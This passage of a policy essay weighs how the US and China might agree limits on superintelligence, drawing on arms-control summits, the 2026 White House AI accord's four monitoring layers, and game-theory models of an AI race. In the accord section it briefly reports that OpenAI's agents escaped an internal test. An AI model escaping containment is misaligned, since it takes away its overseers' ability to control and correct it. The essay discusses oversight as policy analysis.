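That last point is persuasive about hardware but less so about research, which governments would have to police more closely as training methods improved. The objection is therefore most serious for a permanent ban that restricts research, and much weaker against the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, which leaves research legal. A strict treaty could reduce the danger with an expiry date, courts that can overrule the inspectors, and more than two governments in charge, though each would also slow action under the treaty.

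### Why arms control may fail when states need it most

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who advised the Reagan administration on arms control, made a more general argument in *House of Cards* (1992). States want arms control because they fear they might fight, but the hostility behind that fear also makes them unwilling to give up important weapons or trust each other's promises. Friendly states can agree easily, but they would be unlikely to fight even without a treaty. Gray concluded that arms control is available only where states least need it, and that treaties are more a result of good political relations than a cause of them.

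Canada and the United States could probably agree on AI limits easily, but few people worry about a race between them. Gray would expect agreements between Washington and Beijing to require little of either side, and the ones Trump and Xi have reached so far fit that description.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had given the standard reply in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that even enemies share some interests, because neither wants an accidental war or expensive weapons that cancel each other out. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Gray could answer that a hotline limits no weapons. But if his followers conclude from every successful agreement that the parties didn't need it, no evidence could count against their view. A fair test requires judging how badly two states needed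 a limit before checking whether they agreed on one.

Gray was also writing about weapons that states can aim at each other. His argument applies in full to superintelligence if leaders expect to control it, but is much weaker if they think nobody can control it.

### What opponents offer instead

The American government's main alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and it fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control:

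- It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

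The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers internal tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from. The Accord also binds Google, Meta and xAI, at least morally, and none of them is on the Paris Call's lists. Its promise of outside audits also has fewer qualifications than the Call's. An auditor visiting OpenAI in June might well have asked who was watching the agents and how quickly anyone would notice an escape.

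But the Accord has no legal force. Trump calls it morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training at a given level of risk or to tell the government about an accident.

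National testing would add a check from outside the industry. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. He points to prosecution for companies that cause harm, and wrote before Xi's visit that "our guardrail is the DOJ" [Department of Justice] (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)).

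A country can adopt measures like these quickly and change them as the technology changes, without waiting for a rival's consent. If they were mandatory, they could prevent many accidents. Their weakness is that AI accidents cross borders. Australia can follow Kratsios's advice and legislate for its own people, but its laws give it little control over a test in California. Prosecutors can act only after the harm is done.

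Deterrence is meant to restrain foreign rivals without a treaty or foreign inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival coming close to AI dominance could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should try to race ahead alone. The three do not oppose every agreement, as they also want states to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

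The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A government can usually tell when another country has launched a missile, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually and largely out of sight, so a rival might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. MIRI's draft also allows attacks on AI projects, but only after setting out what members may not build. Two governments that relied on deterrence could avoid some mistakes by telling each other which projects they would not tolerate, but they would then already be negotiating a limit.

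## Whether leaders' meetings produce agreements

Nearly every proposal for an AI agreement needs a decision that only heads of government can make, so its supporters often hope for a summit. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. The meetings have so far led to a warning channel that neither government has used and an understanding on military AI that neither has published, so another meeting alone is unlikely to be enough. Summits have helped governments reach agreements on missiles, climate change and hacking, and the history of those agreements suggests some of what else leaders need.

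### Reykjavik and the treaty that followed

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. In response, NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet leaders saw no reason to give up missiles they already had when the American ones were still only planned.

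In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise on their own initiative during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, but both governments rejected the deal. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. By then the negotiators knew exactly where they disagreed. The Soviets wanted to count British and French missiles, while the Americans wanted inspections and limits on SS-20s in Asia as well as in Europe.

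Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting in a letter of 15 September 1986, and he and Reagan met in Reykjavik less than four weeks later. The Americans expected to prepare for a later summit in Washington. But Gorbachev arrived with a full set of proposals, according to American and Soviet records published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, as *The Reykjavik File* (2006). He offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped the demand to count British and French forces.

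That night Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, led a working group that finished after six in the morning. They agreed that each country could keep 6,000 long-range warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A few hours later Gorbachev accepted a limit of 100 medium-range warheads outside Europe for each country, and was willing to allow inspections on Soviet territory.

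That afternoon the leaders went far beyond what their officials had prepared. The Americans proposed to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Gorbachev wanted to eliminate bombers and every other long-range nuclear weapon too. Reagan said he would be happy to get rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do that.

But Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined tests of space-based missile defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan had launched his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles useless, and he thought this restriction would kill it. He offered to share the finished system, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. Neither man gave way, and they parted without a joint statement.

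For some months Gorbachev insisted that his concessions were a single package, so there could be no treaty on medium-range missiles without limits on missile defence. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly in February 1987 for separating the two. On 28 February Gorbachev did so, and the Americans presented a draft treaty in Geneva within a week. In July he gave up the 100 warheads in Asia as well, and the two sides extended the ban to shorter-range missiles. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, removed another obstacle in August by promising to scrap 72 older missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

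Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. The START treaty of 1991 kept the earlier ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, but the plan to abolish all ballistic missiles was never adopted.

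It's hard to say how much of this the summit caused. Gorbachev had already proposed removing medium-range missiles from Europe in January 1986, and he wanted to spend less on the military, so he might have signed a similar treaty anyway. But negotiators had argued for years about the British and French missiles and the Soviet missiles in Asia, and the leaders made progress on both issues in two days. In 1982, two officials, Nitze and Kvitsinsky, had worked out a compromise on a single walk but could not get their governments to accept it.

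### From Copenhagen to Paris

In December 2009 officials from more than 190 countries met in Copenhagen to agree on what should follow the Kyoto targets, which had limited only rich countries' emissions. They had negotiated for two years, but the draft was still nearly 200 pages long and full of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. About 120 leaders came for the last days, when leaders would normally sign a finished text.

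The United States would not accept new limits unless China and other large developing countries acted too and let outsiders check their results. China considered these checks intrusive. On the evening of 18 December, Barack Obama went to see the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and found him already meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Todd Stern, Obama's chief climate negotiator, recounts the episode in *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2024). The five leaders settled on a compromise in which developing countries would report what they had done and accept "international consultations and analysis" of their reports.

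The resulting Copenhagen Accord had only twelve paragraphs. In it, the leaders recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, and rich countries set themselves a goal of raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Each country would choose its own emissions target and submit it by the end of January. Earlier drafts had included a global target for 2050, but the leaders dropped it.

Obama announced the deal and flew home before the full conference had considered it. The Danish chair presented the text at about three in the morning, and delegates from Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan attacked it. Some thought it far too weak, and several objected that a few powerful countries had written it for everyone else. The conference decides by consensus, so it could only "take note" of the Accord, acknowledging that the text existed without adopting it.

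The 2009 Copenhagen climate summit had some lasting results. Governments adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord's contents at Cancún a year later, and the idea that each country should choose its own target became the basis of the Paris Agreement. But it took six years for all of them to accept a new agreement covering both rich and poor countries.

Governments prepared differently for the Paris climate conference. In 2013 they invited every country to announce its target well before the conference, and American and Chinese officials then quietly discussed theirs for about nine months. Obama and Xi announced the results together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, by which time about a fifth of its energy would come from sources other than fossil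 fuels. The announcement made it much harder for American opponents of climate policy to maintain their long-standing argument that China would do nothing, and for other developing countries to cite China's refusal to accept a limit as a reason not to accept one themselves.

More than 180 countries had submitted targets by the time the Paris conference opened on 30 November 2015. The organisers also changed the leaders' role. About 150 of them spoke on the first day and left, and the negotiators had nearly two weeks to finish the text. On the last day, American lawyers found that the text used "shall" instead of "should" in the clause on rich countries meeting targets that covered their whole economies. That legal duty might have required the Senate's approval, which Obama had no chance of getting. The organisers corrected the word, and the conference adopted the agreement on 12 December.

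Countries that join the Paris Agreement must submit a new climate target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the target. This made the agreement easy to join but weak. The first targets would have allowed around 3°C of warming even if every country had met them, and the United States has left twice.

Other things besides the joint announcement had also changed since Copenhagen. Solar panels were far cheaper, and smog in Chinese cities had given Xi his own reasons to burn less coal. As in Putnam's account of the Bonn summit, foreign pressure worked on a government that already had reasons of its own to act.

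Governments could copy the method of the Paris climate agreement for AI safety testing. Each would announce which tests it requires of its companies, and at later meetings they would press those requiring the least to do more. The method would suit a limit on superintelligence much less well, because a single country that stayed outside the limit could defeat it, whereas partial emissions cuts still reduce warming a little.

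### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

American companies complained for years that hackers working for the Chinese state stole their designs and business plans and passed them to Chinese competitors. American agencies spied too, but Washington said they did not steal secrets to benefit American firms. China denied the accusations and did not accept the distinction. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

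Obama then prepared a harsher response. On 1 April 2015 he signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, including those who profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August *The Washington Post* reported that his administration was drawing up sanctions against Chinese firms. Sanctions would have ruined Xi's first state visit to Washington, which was due less than four weeks later.

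Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington in September for several days of talks with American officials. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial advantage of its companies. The understanding did not cover ordinary espionage, so it did not apply to that year's most damaging known breach, in which hackers took the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the US government. American officials blamed China for that breach. The two presidents also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review requests for help with cybercrime, and that a hotline would be set up for disputes over those requests. The ministers first met that December.

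Intrusions did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye counted about 60 successful break-ins by groups based in China in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. It attributed the decline partly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, to his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to work for private clients on the side, and to public exposure by the American government and security firms.

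FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed, so some hackers who seemed to have stopped may just have become more careful. CrowdStrike, another security company, said that groups it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. The understanding probably reinforced a decline that was already under way, though nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of other causes.

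The 2015 agreement between the US and China did not last. A senior official at the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China was well outside it. The following month, US prosecutors charged two men with stealing commercial secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said this broke the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusation. By then Trump had begun his first trade war with China, and the two countries had held only one round of ministerial talks on cyber issues under his presidency, in October 2017.

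Even so, Obama gave up very little for whatever he gained. He only held off on imposing sanctions, and the subject was narrow enough for both presidents to describe in a sentence. His leverage was strongest in the weeks before Xi's visit and faded after Xi went home.

### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Xi received Trump and Putin at a villa in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, had expired in February, and Trump wanted a new one that included China.

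Trump, Xi and Putin talked behind closed doors for about 70 minutes, according to The New Indian Express, or 80 minutes, according to Arab News' *Trump says summit with Xi, Putin ‘making history’*. Even 80 minutes would have given each leader less than half an hour on average, and interpretation would have taken up some of that. The Reykjavik meeting had only two leaders and lasted about ten hours in total.

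Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of what they agreed. It has four points:

- The three countries committed to reform the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
- They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and that states should respect the immunity of one another's officials.
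- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI. The leaders gave no date for the nuclear dialogue, named nobody to lead it, and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals.

Putin told reporters after the meeting in Shenzhen that the three leaders had discussed AI's opportunities and threats, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance and that Xi called for mechanisms to communicate in a crisis. The declaration included neither idea. If the three had wanted a sentence on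 AI, they could have reused what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only Russia would have been new to that commitment.

The most definite point, on the Criminal Court, required no sacrifice from anyone. The court has a warrant out for Putin, Trump's government has sanctioned its officials, and China has never joined it. On nuclear weapons, the three countries' interests conflict. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Beijing has long told the other two to make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. Trump brought no known offer that would have changed China's position.

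The governments had not agreed beforehand on what the meeting was about. Arab News reports that Washington first indicated that Ukraine was off the agenda, and that Trump then said the war would be discussed. Preparation time also seems to have been short. On 6 September, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said only that Moscow had not ruled out a three-way meeting, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Not Ruling Out Trilateral Meeting of Russian, U.S. and Chinese Leaders* (2026).

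Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would keep coordinating. But the day after the meeting, Ryabkov said the preconditions for formal disarmament talks were still missing (Vedomosti's *Рябков: нет оснований для ядерных переговоров РФ, США и КНР* (2026)). The Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov was a little more positive on 25 November, saying diplomats would continue work on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks (Life.ru's *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков* (2026)).

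Defenders of the Shenzhen meeting have a good precedent in the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and Gorbachev first declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. That summit produced no arms agreement either, but the INF Treaty followed two years later. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought Shenzhen could at best start a similar process. Shenzhen is less promising than the comparison suggests, however, because the three governments have no ongoing talks. In 1985 American and Soviet delegations were already negotiating in Geneva, so the leaders could send them new instructions.

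The United States, Russia and China could start with something much smaller than disarmament. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a three-way agreement to give notice before launching certain missiles, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily warned the United States before it test-fired long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The paper also suggests that China open a centre like the ones in Washington and Moscow that pass on urgent messages day and night. American officials used theirs on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that US forces were not on alert against Russia. With training, the staff of these centres could presumably handle warnings about a runaway AI agent too.

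Trump made his main announcement on AI the next day, when he said in the White House briefing room that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may see a deal between two countries as consistent with his opposition to globalist regulation, because it leaves out the UN.

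### What Trump and Xi would need

| Meeting | Work beforehand | What the sides could trade | Who had to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Five years of interrupted talks | Missiles on both sides | Delegations in Geneva |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Two years of talks, with most of the text still in dispute | Money and pledges for reporting | UN climate negotiators |
| Beijing, 2014 | About nine months of quiet talks | Matching climate targets | Negotiators preparing for Paris |
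| Washington, 2015 | Several days of talks under threat of sanctions | Sanctions held back in return for a promise | Ministers meeting twice a year |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | No known draft on arms limits | No known offer | Nobody named |

Five meetings are too few to prove a rule, and famous summits are not a representative sample. Copenhagen suggests that long preparation by officials is not enough for leaders to succeed, since officials there had worked for two years and still left almost everything open. In Reykjavik the leaders had a handful of questions, which they could settle by agreeing on a number or saying yes.

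American and Chinese officials have not yet prepared questions of that sort on AI. They could fairly quickly prepare two for the incident channel, asking the leaders to choose the threshold for a warning and the number of hours a government has to send one. Trump and Xi could settle either point in a few minutes if both delegations had already agreed on the rest. They can't usefully settle "guardrails", because the word could mean anything from a hotline to a ban.

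Agreements on narrow questions leave much unresolved, which is a drawback for supporters of a binding limit. The INF Treaty removed only a small share of the world's nuclear warheads, and Obama and Xi left most spying alone. A bigger problem for these supporters is that Reagan and Gorbachev got their treaty by leaving out missile defence, the technology they disagreed about most. Reagan believed it would protect his country, and he would not restrict research on it even in return for the abolition of nuclear missiles. Trump believes something similar about AI. Washington and Beijing could follow the 1987 example and agree on warnings and tests but not on the race to superintelligence, which is the main danger for anyone who fears superintelligence.

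Reykjavik also gives these supporters some hope. No official on either side would have dared to propose abolishing nuclear weapons, but the two leaders came close to agreeing to it within an afternoon because both hated the weapons. A president and a general secretary who were both frightened of superintelligence might likewise go much further than their staff expected. Trump does not seem frightened of it, so this is unlikely to happen at a summit with him soon.

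The two countries do have things to trade. China wants advanced chips and access to data centres abroad, and the United States wants assurance that Chinese developers are not secretly doing what American ones have agreed to stop. Obama used his leverage by threatening sanctions and holding them back while Meng negotiated. Trump's Commerce Department instead issued its rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, apparently without asking for anything on AI safety in return. The administration could still offer to suspend the rules. But KJZZ reports that on 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell it none, so he does not seem to be inviting a negotiation.

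The AI dialogue is better placed for follow-up than the nuclear one because Bessent and He Lifeng already lead it, though both have many other duties. In 2015 Obama and Xi named the ministries that would run their cyber talks and set a date for the first round, but the talks lapsed within about two years. Trump and Xi's Florida meeting could be more useful than a second three-way summit if they name the agencies that will run the AI channel and give officials a deadline for proposing a definition of an incident.

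## Whether rivals can agree while they are racing

On the day Xi flew home from Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters why he didn't want to work more closely with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, and he put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News. No summit will produce a limit on AI if every leader in a race has to think this way, but whether they do depends on what each government would do if it knew that the other would stop. A government that would race anyway has to be rewarded or threatened before it will agree, while one that would rather stop too only needs a reason to believe that its rival will stop.

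### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if both had kept the agreement. In an assurance problem, each side prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, and cheats only because it fears the other will.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) illustrates the assurance problem with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. They all prefer stag, but a hunter who suspects another is about to leave will chase a rabbit himself.

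Jervis argues that the fear of being cheated is the main obstacle to cooperation, so a state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. By this reasoning, a long American lead is a reason to try an agreement, provided that the United States would discover Chinese cheating before China caught up. MIRI estimates that China would need about six months to overtake a paused United States, which suggests that inspectors would have to detect cheating in less time than that.

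Governments sometimes fail to consider joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, but did not mention that neither might. Trump's claim that whoever wins at AI wins overall also leaves out the possibility of joint restraint.

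### A worked example

Suppose two equally matched states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are illustrative. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. If both hold back, each gets 6. But if either state races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe, in which case both get −50 instead.

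A state that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − q and −50 with probability q. On average that is 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q. The same method gives the other results:

| What the two states do | Average result for this state | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 10 − 60q | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Both race | 5 − 55q | 2.25 | −0.5 | −6 |
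| It holds back and its rival races | −50q | −2.5 | −5 | −10 |

At q = 5 percent the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gets 7 by racing against a rival that holds back and only 6 by holding back too. The payoff from racing against such a rival is 10 − 60q, which falls to 6 at q = 4/60, or about 6.7 percent. Above that level, a state does better by holding back if its rival does too.

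Racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The rival has already created the danger, so a state that holds back doesn't make itself safer and gives up its chance of the prize. Racing would improve its payoff by 5 − 5q, where q is the probability of catastrophe, and this is more than zero unless catastrophe is certain. Two governments terrified of superintelligence could therefore still race to build it.

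A state will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If p is that confidence, then at q = 10 percent, holding back is worth 6p − 5(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 4p − 0.5(1 − p). These are equal when 6.5p = 4.5, so the state must be about 69 percent sure of its rival. At q = 20 percent, the equation becomes 12p = 4, and 33 percent is enough. The more a government fears catastrophe, the less proof it needs of its rival's good faith, so an imperfect inspection system could be enough for two frightened governments.

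Washington may be underestimating how willing China is to hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. On the other side, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba is not the Chinese government, but an American president who relied on that distinction would be taking a serious risk. The paper also points out that states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, so they may not agree on who is ahead.

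The 6.7 percent threshold assumes that winning is worth 10. If it were worth 100, q would have to reach about 63 percent before joint restraint became stable. A leader who thinks the winner will dominate the world could therefore still want to race despite a very high risk of catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses a similar model to argue that even a small risk can make an agreement possible. A 10 percent risk is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

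Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the size of the prize is a reason for restraint. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, a race to build it makes both war between the great powers and loss of control more likely. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance problem. This is persuasive about states that care most about survival. But a bigger prize makes racing more tempting as well as more dangerous, and logic alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

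### When the two sides judge the danger differently

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study a similar choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Suppose a state that speeds up while its rival stays careful raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. In their model, it will speed up unless the shared harm from a risky AGI exceeds 30 percent of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. They assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks, and leave differing perceptions to later work. A difference in perceptions between Washington and Beijing could easily decide the outcome.

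In the worked example, suppose that one government is alarmed and puts q at 20 percent, while the other is relaxed and puts it at 2 percent. The relaxed government gets 8.8 by racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. The alarmed government can work this out, and it expects −6 if it races too and −10 if it holds back. It therefore also races, although it expects the result to be terrible. Better inspections would not help, because the relaxed government would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

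The two could still make a deal, because the alarmed government would give up a lot to avoid the race. It could offer the relaxed one money, technology or access to its markets in return for holding back, and withdraw these benefits if the other raced. Benefits worth 3 would raise the relaxed government's result from joint restraint to 9, just above the 8.8 it gets from racing alone. Because that advantage is so small, the relaxed government would need to be about 96 percent sure that its rival was holding back before it did the same. Benefits worth 6 would lower that to about 60 percent, but the alarmed government would then need to be 67 percent sure instead of 33.

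Trump's public statements suggest that the United States is the government less worried about AI risk, so China would have to induce it to agree. The most obvious inducement is advanced chips, but the United States controls those and China wants them. Beijing would have to offer something that matters as much to Trump as the chips do to China, and it hasn't publicly proposed anything of the kind.

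The alarmed government could instead share evidence from its own accidents, perhaps over the planned incident channel, to try to persuade the other. But the rival may think the warning is a trick, and Trump already suspects China of wanting to slow American companies down. The less worried government also has a reason not to look persuaded, because a state that seems to need cooperation badly invites its rival to demand more in return, as Jervis observes.

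### Agreement may get harder as superintelligence gets closer

Because real governments choose more than once, Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Each state can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat works well while AGI seems far off, because a permanent race would deprive both states of years of the ordinary gains from AI that a stable agreement would bring. Once AGI could arrive in the next round, a state that cheated might win before the punishment hurt it. The threat also works only if a careful pace would bring both sides better returns in the meantime than an all-out race, which is doubtful when investors reward the fastest companies.

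*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a pause is stable under a wider range of conditions when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because neither can count on winning. Certainty encourages them to race. A government that waits for proof that superintelligence is close may therefore find its rival least willing to stop once the proof arrives. But the proof could also make both governments more afraid, which would make agreement easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when a model of the race includes risks that accumulate over time.

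Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. According to their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about the technology, could sustain a joint pause once losing control was about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced, because the careful state might still win and everyone would then be safe. In the worked example above, a state never pauses while its rival races, because one racer is enough to create the danger.

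The paper also describes a situation in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races to catch up. American opponents of a pause fear this, and the model suggests that a large lead would make it more likely. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and one of its authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban. Its main result is still useful because it shows that a state could pause out of self-interest, but it doesn't establish that the United States or China is in that position now.

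### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous uses of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of inspection and control was working. Baruch also insisted that punishment for violations be "immediate and certain" and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, notes that the report he based his plan on had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

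Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them, finished or unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

Each plan asked the other side to take the bigger risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their mines and laboratories and abandoned their own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building some. During either transition, one side would have held back while the other might not have, and holding back alone is the worst position in the worked example.

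Moscow did soften its position slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin in November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not include international control. Stalin let him add permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no chance in the Security Council. A former adviser to the French delegation recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviets made another proposal in 1947, which he thought was very similar to the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

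A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If so, the Soviet Union was in a prisoner's dilemma and would have cheated on any agreement it could. But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which sounds more like an assurance problem. In both problems, a state that expects its rival to keep the bomb will build its own, so Stalin's behaviour doesn't show which one he faced.

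Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Washington and Beijing would need to do something like this with AI. Otherwise the Americans would ask to inspect Chinese data centres before easing their chip controls, and the Chinese would ask for the chips first. The United States could instead release a batch of chips each time China opened a group of data centres to inspection, and stop if the inspectors found anything wrong.

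### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

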